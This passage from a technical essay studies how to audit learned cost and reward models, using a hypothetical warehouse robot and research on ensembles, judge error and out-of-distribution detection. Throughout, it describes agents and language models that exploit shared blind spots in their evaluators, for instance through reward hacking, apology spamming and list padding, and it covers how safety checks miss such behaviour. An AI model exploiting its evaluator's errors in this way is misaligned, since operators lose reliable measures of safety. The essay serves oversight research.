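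The model therefore predicts half the true effect of crowding in the back corridor. Whenever the warehouse is busier than average, the robot takes the back corridor and expects to save b/2 for each unit of crowding, though it saves nothing. If crowding follows a standard normal distribution, the false saving averages

b / (2√(2π)) ≈ 0.2b

or 0.4 seconds per trip if b is two seconds. A second model trained on other clips splits the coefficient in the same way and confirms the saving. Both models are accurate on held-out clips and hardly change when retrained, because so few clips come from the back corridor.

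Bastani and colleagues also tested the usual methods on a simulation of refugee resettlement, in which an algorithm assigns refugees to cities to raise employment. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than chance. They trained each model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used it to assign 1,000 others among 43 locations. The models predicted employment gains of around 60%. Rescoring the assignments with models trained on random resamples of the same data removed most of the false gain for one type of random forest, reduced it for another type of model, and did not reduce it for a regularized regression. The simulation did not include a model trained on entirely separate data, so only the two theoretical examples support the case against data splits.

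A false gain in a simulation does not show that the real programme has no effect. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-estimated the benefit of their own resettlement algorithm with methods that rely on recorded outcomes. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, they reported gains of a consistent size, most of them statistically significant. Similarly, if a replica wrongly confirms a low cost, the check was weak, but the robot may still be safe.

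One of the methods that Bansak and colleagues used combines a model's predictions with a correction from real outcomes, and warehouse operators can do something similar. They average the replica's scores over all the robot's hours, then add the average difference between reviewers' measurements and the replica's scores in a random sample of those hours:

estimated true cost = average of C over all hours + average of (true cost − C) over audited hours

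Suppose C averages 2.4 seconds per hour over 1,000 hours, and reviewers find an average of 0.9 seconds per hour more than C in 100 hours chosen at random. The estimate is then 3.3 seconds per hour, and it is unbiased whatever errors C makes, because the audit measures those errors where the robot goes. A good replica makes the estimate more precise. If true cost has a standard deviation of four seconds across hours and C's errors have a standard deviation of two, the standard error is about 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.4 for the audit alone. Matching that precision without the replica would take about 400 audited hours.

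## Errors that all the replicas share

If five replicas all predict a low cost for a state, either the state is safe or all five underestimate its danger, and the scores look the same in both cases. How strongly their agreement indicates safety depends on how much of their error is shared and where that shared error comes from.

### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how shared error limits a group of reward models or language-model judges. Their algebra applies equally to cost models. For one starting situation, write the score that model j gives a candidate as

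score = true cost + bⱼ + c + uⱼ

The offset bⱼ is the same for every candidate in that situation, so it leaves their order unchanged. The shared error c varies between candidates but is the same for all the models, and the individual error uⱼ is specific to model j. Both errors average zero over the candidates, and the two are independent.

Let σ² be the variance of one model's error, c + uⱼ, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two models, which here equals the fraction of σ² that comes from c. Averaging J models leaves c as it was and divides the individual variance by J:

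variance of the average's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

Models with independent errors would achieve σ²/J, so the group is worth only

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With J = 5 and ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.68σ² and the effective number is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. An unlimited supply of such replicas would be worth 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Disagreement measures the other part of the error. If the models have the same offset, the average squared distance of their scores from their mean is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which is 0.32σ² in the example. This and the variance of the mean's error add up to σ², so as ρ rises, the models agree more closely but their mean becomes less accurate. In the example, the scores typically lie 0.57σ from their mean, but the mean is typically wrong by 0.82σ. Bakshi and Bose found a larger discrepancy among their five scorers, whose disagreement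 understated the spread of their errors on the planner's proposals by a factor of up to 2.8. A factor of 2.8 would require a correlation of about 0.85 in this simple model.

Afrin and Shihab also bound the effect of search. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and the agent picks the best of K candidates by average score, the expected error in its favor, excluding the offset, is at most √(2v log K), where v is the variance of the average's error. For 100 candidates, the bound is 3.0σ with one model, 2.5σ with the five models in the example, and 1.4σ with five independent models.

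The split also shows how much of a gap a replica can reveal. Suppose the robot trained against one classifier, the errors are normal, and selection has produced a gap of five seconds per hour. With ρ = 0.6, a fresh replica would on average miss three of those seconds too, so comparing the two classifiers would reveal only two seconds. Training against the average of five classifiers would make the gap smaller, because most of the individual errors would cancel. But c would then account for 0.60/0.68, or 88%, of the remaining error, so a sixth classifier would reveal only 12% of the gap.

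### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

The correlation ρ is a correlation between errors, so calculating it requires true costs. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can replace them. Take any function h of the candidates that averages zero, add it to the true cost, and subtract it from every model's error:

(true cost + h) + (error − h) = true cost + error

Detecting an error that all the replicas share takes either an outside judgement or an assumption about how the errors are structured, because the scores alone are the same whether or not the error exists. Suppose all five classifiers give a pass beside a crouching worker a score of 0.02. The scores are correct if the true cost is 0.02, and each is too low by 0.98 if the true cost is 1. Their average, their spread and the correlations between them are identical in the two cases, so adding replicas or combining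 them differently would not help.

### When the outside judge is wrong

If an outside reviewer measures the true cost plus an error η with variance τ², each model's apparent error is its real error minus η. On a clip where the reviewer overestimates the danger by one second, all five classifiers seem to underestimate it by an extra second. The reviewer's noise therefore looks like shared error, and it raises the apparent variance of the average's error from v to v + τ². It doesn't affect the disagreement between models, because η cancels when one model's apparent error is subtracted from another's.

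*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question for which the answer key lists B but all four language models tested chose D. Either the models share a mistake or the key is wrong.

Two judges with independent errors can remove this effect. Write e for the error of the average score. The operators measure it against each judge, multiply the two results for each candidate, and average the products:

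average of (e − η₁)(e − η₂) = v

The cross terms vanish if the judges' errors average zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with e. Afrin and Shihab simulated four models with a true v of 0.625. As they raised the variance of the judges' noise from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, the estimate from one judge rose from 0.87 to 1.12 to 1.63, while the estimate from two judges stayed at 0.62.

The correction fails if the judges make the same mistakes as the models. With a single judge, the apparent variance is

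v + τ² − 2 Cov(e, η)

This estimate is too low whenever the covariance exceeds τ²/2. Bakshi and Bose derive about the same threshold for a related problem, in which a labeller's comparisons determine how heavily a planner relies on its scorer. With two reviewers, the measurement can miss the shared error entirely. If both mistake the crouching worker for a stack of crates, as the classifiers do, the measured error on that clip is zero. Reviewers who follow the same instructions as the people who labelled the training clips are therefore poorly suited to measuring shared error.

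Afrin and Shihab recommend judges that work by different mechanisms, which in the warehouse could mean a laser that measures distance and a reviewer watching a second camera. They also compared two learned judges from different model families. The judges' rankings of answers correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions, so at least one judge was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended ones. Only the simulation confirms the two-judge correction. On real mathematics answers, where one judge was an exact check, 80 questions gave a guarantee too loose to be useful. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a precise guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs of answers.

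### What ensembles of reward models achieved

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization, the fall in true reward under heavy search. The researchers trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. A larger model served as the true reward and labeled the data, and in some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the labels. They then optimized a language model against the mean of the five scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. For a cost model, the equivalent of the lowest score is the highest predicted cost.

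With best-of-n on up to 12,500 candidates, the two cautious rules showed no overoptimization. The final true reward was up to about 30% higher than with single models when the labels were clean and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the true reward under the plain mean still declined with heavy search. All five models had learned from the same reversed labels, so they probably shared part of the resulting error. The success of the lowest-score rule suggests that at least one model usually gave the exploited answers a lower score. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty on KL distance. A single model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the final reward.

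Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion when they compared ensembles whose members had separate pretraining runs (the long first stage of training on general text) with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning (the short final stage on the labels). When one of their largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, 89% of the apparent gain remained under models with the same pretraining and 76% under models with different pretraining. Different pretraining therefore revealed about twice as much of the overestimate. Ensembles with varied pretraining also performed better. A larger reward model scored the selected summary above the starting policy's summary 85% of the time when a single model made the selection, 87% when an ensemble with varied fine-tuning did, and 90% when an ensemble with varied pretraining did.

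But every reward model in the ensemble rewarded some of the same failures. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the labelled data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. Training for factual consistency instead produced short summaries with few numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the language model had moved to regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, the preferred summaries in the labelled data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, and every reward model extended that pattern to far longer texts.

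The source of the labels may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the same model that defined the truth and reversed some at random, so the labels contained no systematic mistakes for the replicas to share. Eisenstein and colleagues used labels from people. A cost model trained on reviewers' judgements is closer to the second case.

Afrin and Shihab later measured the shared error in five public reward models from three families, using a sixth model as the reference. A group of four that included all three families was worth about 1.5 independent models, while pairs from one family were worth only 1.1 to 1.2. Noise in the reference would make these figures too low. An ensemble can make the predicted score much more accurate without choosing much better answers. When the highest-scoring of 32 answers was chosen, moving from one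 model to four reduced the overestimate of its quality by 33% with one answer generator and 46% with another, but reduced the loss compared with the best available answer by only 10% and 16%.

A second experiment checked mathematics answers exactly and tested every combination of the five models. The average of all five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average. The answers came from a small model that solved only 3% of the problems, so this comparison is weak evidence about stronger agents.

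### Errors across model families

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a comparison of 349 models, this agreement was more common between models that shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

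Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula for the effective number to nine judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people defined the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9. Some items were ambiguous even to people, but where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.7.

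A vote can be less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Shared mistakes are rarer on some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. Four of the six were confirmed as shared errors on inspection, and each of those came from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had applied.

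A vote can also pass the judges' shared blind spots on to the agent. In the experiments of Yue and Vance, which used judges from four laboratories, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three rejected it too in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers about capitals of former states. The two language models trained on that vote then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals of former states that they had known before.

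Pretraining is one source of shared errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained on identical preference data but built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. The Llama-based models favored words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers traced the difference to the original language models and found it hard to train away. Replicas built on the same pretrained model would share its preference, so comparing them would not reveal it, but adding a replica built on the other model could.

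These studies concern language, and none tested robot cost models. Small classifiers trained from scratch would not share pretraining, but they could still share clips, reviewers and cameras.

### Why replicas can disagree about a blind spot

Replicas might be expected to disagree about noise and agree about a blind spot, and Yue and Vance's results fit that expectation. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, so comparing it with the others exposed these one-off errors. Judges from several laboratories shared the doubt about former states, which spread to new questions. Bakshi and Bose report the reverse for their planner. Their scorers disagreed about overrated states and agreed where the researchers believed the planner was exploiting noise.

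Both patterns are possible because replicas agree wherever something they share determines the score, whether the score is right or wrong. Their scores differ at random where training doesn't determine them.

Replicas that learn from the same labels can agree because of noise in those labels. If one reviewer mislabels a clip, every classifier trained on that clip may repeat the mistake, although a classifier trained on fresh clips would not. The error can be split into three independent parts: s from the random seed, d from the particular clips and labels, and c from everything that would persist with fresh data of the same kind. Suppose their variances are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Replicas trained on the same clips share d and c, so their errors correlate at 0.6, as in the earlier example. Replicas trained on separate clips share only c, so their errors correlate at 0.2. Five replicas trained on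 the same clips are therefore worth about 1.5 independent models, and five trained on separate clips are worth about 2.8.

The operators can measure two of these parts without any true costs. With A as the installed classifier, B as a replica on the same clips and C as a replica on new clips,

variance of (A − B) = 2 Var(s) = 0.8

variance of (A − C) = 2 [Var(s) + Var(d)] = 1.6

Half of the first figure is the seed's contribution, and half of the difference between the two figures is the clips' contribution. The persistent part c cancels in both lines, as the identification result implies.

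A blind spot caused by missing training data can make replicas disagree, as with the unlabelled mezzanine, but it can also make them agree. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes networks built from ReLU units, which make a network's output piecewise linear. Outside the range of the networks' data, their outputs all continued in straight lines in the same direction, so the networks agreed closely and were badly wrong. Replicas would likewise agree about the crouching worker if they all relied on the height of an outline.

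Wrong labels cause more persistent errors than missing labels do. If the reviewers' instructions count passing behind a worker's back as safe, every classifier will learn to score it as safe, and new clips labelled under the same instructions will confirm that score.

This explains the planner's results on the drawer task, where the scorers disagreed about a corner without data but agreed when the human labels didn't give the order of the close pairs. The plate task is harder to settle because all five scorers learned from the same labels. Bakshi and Bose had 2,000 labelled plate pairs, enough to train scorers on four separate sets of 500. If those scorers disagreed about the planner's choices, the error would come from the particular labels in each set, and if they agreed, it would come from something common to all four sets.

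The table gives the expected agreement with the installed classifier for three kinds of replica. The new clips come from the same period and areas as the old ones.

| Source of the error | Kind of error | New seed, same clips | New clips, same reviewers | Different pretraining, same clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in training, in a well-covered area | Noise | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
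| Slips in the labels of single clips | Noise | Mostly agree | Disagree | Mostly agree |
| No clips of the region, and nothing else settles its score | Blind spot, if the installed classifier happens to score it as safe | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree most |
| No clips of the region, but common features or pretraining settle its score | Blind spot | Agree | Agree | May disagree |
| Reviewers consistently label a danger as safe | Blind spot | Agree | Agree | Agree |
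| Cameras do not record the danger | Blind spot | Agree | Agree | Agree |

Disagreement is still useful for deciding what to audit. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was wrong on 9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and on 37% of the rest. *Wrong Together* (2026), which tests groups of language models as stand-ins for human users, found that the models disagreed more about an invalid estimate of a difference than about a valid one 87% of the time. Sending the most disputed estimates to people removed many of the errors, but about half of the estimates left to the models remained unresolved, wherever the researchers set the cutoff.

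Labelling the most disputed cases may not improve training much either. In a small pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained language models on either the most disputed prompts or random ones. Across three pairs of runs, an outside judge scored the models trained on disputed prompts an average of 0.023 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the effect could be zero. The warehouse operators should therefore use part of their audit to check a random sample of the states that the robot visits and every replica scores as safe.

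## Whether violating states lie in the training data and whether they cluster

After an audit, the operators have a set of states that the cost model passed and that reviewers judged unsafe. They can compare these violations with the clips the model learned from. Neural networks tend to do well on inputs like their training data and worse on others. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives this as the rationale for out-of-distribution detection, which tries to recognize inputs that don't come from the same source as the training data. Distance from the data does not by itself show whether a violation comes from a blind spot or from noise. In common situations, noise can produce violations far from the data, and blind spots can produce violations close to it. Distances are still useful if the operators choose the right comparison group and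 check whether the violations resemble each other.

### What to compare the violations with

A trained agent reaches states outside its cost model's training data even when nothing is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that an optimized policy may produce outputs that were rare or absent in that data, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this drift grows during training. So if most of the robot's violations lie far from the labelled clips, the operators can conclude little until they know how far away its safe states lie.

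The comparison group should consist of states that the same policy reached, that the cost model scored under the limit, and that reviewers confirmed as safe. Their predicted costs should be similar to those of the violations, because states just under the limit may differ from the rest in other ways. Each event should contribute only one state. A three-second near miss filmed at ten frames per second yields 30 almost identical frames, which would look like a cluster and make the results seem more precise than they are.

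Unsafe states that the cost model flagged are a useful second comparison group. Unsafe states may be rarer in the training data than safe ones, so violations can lie farther from that data just because they are unsafe.

The AUROC, a common summary of such a comparison, is the probability that a randomly chosen violation lies farther from the data than a randomly chosen safe state. A value of 0.5 means no difference. If there is no real difference, an audit with 30 violations and 300 safe states will give an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 95% of the time.

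### Distance to the nearest training clip

The simplest measure is the distance between a state's features and those of the closest training clip. Features are a list of numbers describing the state, such as pixel values or the outputs of the network's last hidden layer. Using the tenth-closest clip instead reduces the influence of a single odd clip. To set a threshold, the operators compute the same distance for held-out clips and take the value that 95% of these distances fall below.

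This works poorly when the list is long, because almost all points are then about equally far apart. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues drew 10,000 random points on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions. The closest pair was 1.25 apart, compared with about 1.41 for a typical pair.

Random variation in the distances between clips can hide a difference that matters for safety. Suppose each clip has 500 independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, and one of them records a worker's posture. The squared distance between two random clips averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 63. A crouch five standard deviations from the usual posture adds only about 25 to that average.

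### Mahalanobis distance

A better measure allows for how the features normally vary:

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is the state's list of features, μ is the average over the training clips, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training clips vary little. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. States at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 4.5, because the two features usually rise and fall together.

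If the features follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a threshold directly. With 128 features, D² averages 128 and exceeds about 168 for only 1% of ordinary inputs. Real features are rarely normally distributed, so a threshold from held-out clips is safer.

The greater weakness is that the classifier learned its features for another purpose. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Irrelevant features also made detection worse. Keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding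 those directions required examples of the outliers, and directions that exposed one set of outliers made others harder to detect.

The warehouse classifier would have the same trouble with the crouching worker. The worker resembles a stack of crates, which lowers the worker's score and also makes the distance small. The operators should therefore repeat the measurement with features from a general-purpose vision network, which is more likely to represent people and crates differently. Li and colleagues found that larger networks with broader pretraining did better. But on a difficult set of images, even with their largest network's features, no distance measure could bring the error below 5%.

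### Density models

A density model trained on the clips without their labels estimates how probable each kind of input is. The obvious rule is to flag any state whose likelihood is below that of nearly all held-out clips.

The likelihood that a generative model assigns to a state can be a very poor guide to whether the state resembles the training data. When researchers trained such models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) concludes that likelihood alone cannot identify inputs like the training data. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that these models' likelihoods were strongly biased towards simple images, and that correcting for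 complexity made the same models effective at detecting images unlike the training data.

An input can have a high density and still be abnormal. In a standard normal distribution with 100 dimensions, the density at the centre is about e⁵⁰ times the density at a typical sample, but almost every sample lies about 10 units from the centre because so little volume is close to it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether the likelihood is typical, which also flags values that are too high. This caught several of the sets that had fooled the simple rule of flagging only low likelihoods. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) combines the likelihood with an estimate of how many directions the data can vary in near the input,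 and its results match or beat the best earlier ones for the same kind of model.

If a tall crate blocks the warehouse robot's camera, the image will be nearly uniform, and the simple rule might rate it as more ordinary than any real scene.

The best test for unusual inputs depends partly on where they come from, so better density models do not solve the whole problem. In an example from Li and colleagues, the training data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and the outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the training data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 0.92 because it flags only points on the right, where the outliers are.

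### Distance as a warning of reward hacking

The most thorough recent use of these measures concerns reward models. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each response into 128 or 256 numbers, and trained it to discard whatever does not help predict people's preferences. They then trained four language models with reinforcement learning and tested them on 15 datasets. GPT-4 marked a response as hacked if it was repetitive, overcautious or off topic.

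The hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the normal responses of the same trained models, which stayed close to the responses from before reinforcement learning. This comparison, which the warehouse operators also need, shows that drift alone did not produce the outliers. The share of responses that were outliers at the 1% level stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Stopping training at that rise gave better models.

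Penalizing the distance during training helped most where hacking remained. On prompts about harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama2-7B model trained with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against one trained without it, lost 16.3%, and tied the rest. On ordinary requests for help, where InfoRM had already removed the visible hacking, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%.

The method depends heavily on the compressed features. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. Within InfoRM, the groups overlapped under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance, which compares only directions, was close to zero for all the groups. An operator applying the formula to an ordinary cost classifier therefore has little reason to expect it to work as well.

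Large distances in Miao and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that something went wrong, but they do not separate a blind spot from noisy scores in a region with little data. Miao and colleagues measured distance from the responses of the model before reinforcement learning, so an outlier differs from the starting policy's usual responses but may still lie inside the reward model's training data. They also discarded the most extreme of those reference responses to make the rest look normally distributed, which shrinks the estimated spread and could cause the test to flag more than 1% of ordinary responses. GPT-4 judged only whether a response showed a familiar symptom of hacking, so its labels do not show whether the reward model would overrate the response again after retraining.

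### Violations far from the data

A model can be right about inputs that are unlike its training data, and wrong about inputs that resemble it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of its test images. When they brightened the images by a factor of two, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, and at a factor of four it fell to 37.9%. A detector that rejected every image brightened by a factor of two would therefore mostly reject correct answers. Similarly, the planner in Bakshi and Bose's window task spent most of its time outside the training data and still improved.

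If the cost model extrapolates well, its violations may lie far from the training data only because all of the robot's states do. Comparing the share of violations that are far away with the share of safe states that are equally far corrects for this. Suppose 80% of the violations exceed the distance threshold. If 75% of the safe states also exceed it, a large distance hardly changes the odds that a state the model passed is a violation. If only 10% do, a large distance multiplies those odds by eight.

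Even a clear difference in distance from the training data does not show whether the cost model has a persistent error or its scores scatter for lack of labels. Telling these apart requires comparing replicas of the model. In both cases, the operators need labels from the distant region, and finding that region is the most practical use of a distance measure.

### Violations close to the data

If the reviewers' instructions were wrong, as in the example of passing behind a worker's back, the training clips closest to a violation contain the same mistake. A violation surrounded by those clips still looks like a borderline case that the model narrowly got wrong. The operators can check for this by giving the 20 training clips nearest each violation to new reviewers who work from independent instructions. If the new reviewers reverse most of the labels in the same direction, the labels are systematically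 wrong. Reversals in both directions suggest ordinary labeling mistakes.

A missing feature can also place violations among the training clips. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) took a simulated agent that had learned to catch falling fruit and moved it to a version of the game in which some fruit was bad. The agent could not observe the type of fruit, so good and bad fruit produced identical states that called for opposite actions. The researchers note that anomaly detection does not apply directly to such blind spots, because the states are not rare.

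Suppose the classifier's inputs leave out the weight of a warehouse robot's load, and a certain pass is safe with a light load but unsafe with a heavy one. If one in five of the labelled clips of that pass shows a heavy load, the classifier learns a 20% probability of violation and classifies the pass as safe. Each violation has the same features as the safe clips, so its distance from the training data is zero. A robot that gets more reward for heavy loads can raise the share of unsafe passes from 20% towards 100%, even though the mixed labels look like noise.

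Having two reviewers label each clip can help tell these cases apart. If they often disagree about the same clip, the labels are noisy. If they agree about every clip, but clips that look identical to the classifier receive different labels, the classifier lacks a feature required to distinguish them.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues separated noisy labels from systematic error with the Dawid–Skene algorithm. It starts with a guess at which states are blind spots, estimates from that guess how often the labels are wrong, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats. To see why this beats a majority vote, suppose 10% of states are blind spots, and reviewers report a violation on 40% of visits to a blind spot and, by mistake, on 2% of visits to other states. A state with one report in ten visits then has about a 3% chance of being a blind spot and a state with three has about a 97%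 chance, but a majority vote would call both safe.

When the feedback came from randomly chosen states and the judge accepted only the best action, the method's F1 score on states without any feedback was 0.99. (The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of blind spots found, and 1 is perfect.) With a more lenient judge, the score was 0.52 when the judge corrected the agent's own behaviour and between 0.15 and 0.27 when the judge demonstrated the task. An expert demonstrator avoids bad fruit, so the demonstrations contained little about the states where the agent would go wrong. The judge was a program, and the blind spots were in the agent's view of the world rather than in a cost model, but demonstrations should also reveal little about blind spots in a cost model.

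There is also some direct evidence against treating closeness to the training data as reassuring. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model with increasingly strong penalties for leaving its starting behaviour, then optimized each against the average of three reward models. The most heavily penalized version gave answers closest to the reward models' training data but had the highest score for reward hacking, 146 compared with 43 and 31. This evidence is weak because three conditions fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, and because for most of the training the measured gap had the opposite sign to the one hacking would produce.

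### Errors among typical inputs

Even with correct labels and all the necessary features, a classifier can be wrong at points that look ordinary. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart two spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. After 50 million training points, it made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then searched for errors by starting at a random point and moving it along its sphere in the direction that most increased the network's loss, and found errors at an average distance of just 0.18 from the start.

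These errors lay on the same sphere as the training data. Training used about 25 million points on that sphere, but a fresh random point would still be about 1.2 away from the nearest of them. A nearest-neighbour test therefore has no obvious way to distinguish an error from any other new point.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors on this task must be close to most inputs, however the network arranges them. If the network is right on a share p of the points in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

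Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of one in 1,000, this comes to 0.14.

Such errors do not fit neatly under noise or blind spots. A simpler network trained on a million points also passed a test on 20 million points despite hidden errors, and most of its 500 internal coefficients were outside the correct range. After 50 million training points, all of the coefficients were correct and the errors were gone. More data of the same kind removed the errors, as it would remove noise, but until then a search could lead directly to them.

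Later work limits how far this result applies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the geometry of spheres probably does not by itself explain the errors that people can provoke in real image classifiers, because real images have far more structure. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasize errors just outside the realistic inputs. If those inputs occupy a thin surface in a much larger space, a classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong a short distance from it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found errors both on and off this surface in image classifiers. The usual small, deliberate alterations moved images off the surface, and resistance to the errors on it was related to ordinary generalization.

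The robot cannot adjust individual pixels, so it can reach only the errors that its movements bring into view. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors when inputs had fewer than 100 dimensions, which offers some reassurance for a cost model that takes only a few inputs, such as speed and position. If the model takes camera images, the operators would have to let the robot search for errors and then audit what it finds.

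### Scattered and recurring violations

Noise should produce violations with little in common, while a blind spot that the agent exploits should produce the same behaviour repeatedly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes such a blind spot in a language model's reward model, which had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The language model kept apologizing until its training collapsed.

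Research on image classifiers has produced methods for finding such groups, called error slices. *VISLIX* (2025) represents each mistake by features of the object and its surroundings, then uses a clustering algorithm to find dense groups and set isolated mistakes aside. It also looks for correct detections close to each group, which gives an error rate for that kind of case. *CB-SLICE* (2026) groups mistakes by the human-readable concepts that the model got wrong. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches directly for groups of closely spaced examples with a high error rate, without needing predefined groups. Automatic clusters still need a human check, because methods of this type often failed to produce coherent groups in several studies cited by *HiBug2* (2025).

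A robot's violations can cluster in one aisle even if it isn't exploiting the classifier's errors. It may spend most of its day there, or that aisle may have more people in it. Unlike a count of violations, the share of dangerous passes that the classifier misses in each place accounts for both possibilities. Any batch of random errors also contains some apparent pattern, so the operators should identify a suspicious cluster in one batch of audits and test it in the next.

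Violations that look scattered can still share a cause. Those caused by heavy loads would occur all over the floor and show people in every posture, so clustering the images would not group them. The operators would find the group only if they included the load's weight from the robot's logs.

What we can infer from a recurring violation depends on what changed between occurrences. If it recurs with one policy and one fixed classifier, the cause may be a single memorized error. If policies trained from different random seeds all learn the same behaviour, the error is easy to find and worth exploiting. If they learn it even against classifiers trained on fresh clips, the error also persists when the classifier is retrained, which rules out noise.

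Agreement between policies can be strong evidence even with a few runs. Suppose the warehouse has 12 aisles and each of five policies has its highest miss rate in an aisle picked at random. The chance that at least four share an aisle is about 0.3%. This assumes that every aisle is equally likely to come out worst by chance, which requires a similar number of dangerous passes in each.

### An audit of the warehouse robot

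In a hypothetical audit, reviewers find 84 separate dangerous passes. The classifier caught 44 of them and missed 40. The reviewers also confirm 400 safe states with similar predicted costs. The operators set each distance threshold so that 5% of held-out clips exceed it.

| Share beyond the threshold | Classifier's own features | General vision features |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out clips | 5% | 5% |
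| Robot's safe states | 30% | 30% |
| Missed dangerous passes | 35% | 65% |

In the classifier's own features, the missed passes are seven times as likely as held-out clips to be far from the data, but the robot's safe states are nearly as likely to be far away. The difference between the missed passes and the safe states is five percentage points, which is smaller than its standard error of about eight. In the general vision features, that difference is 35 points, so many of the missed passes look unusual in a way that the classifier's features do not capture.

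An earlier batch of missed passes had included several crouching workers, so the operators count the new ones by type of aisle.

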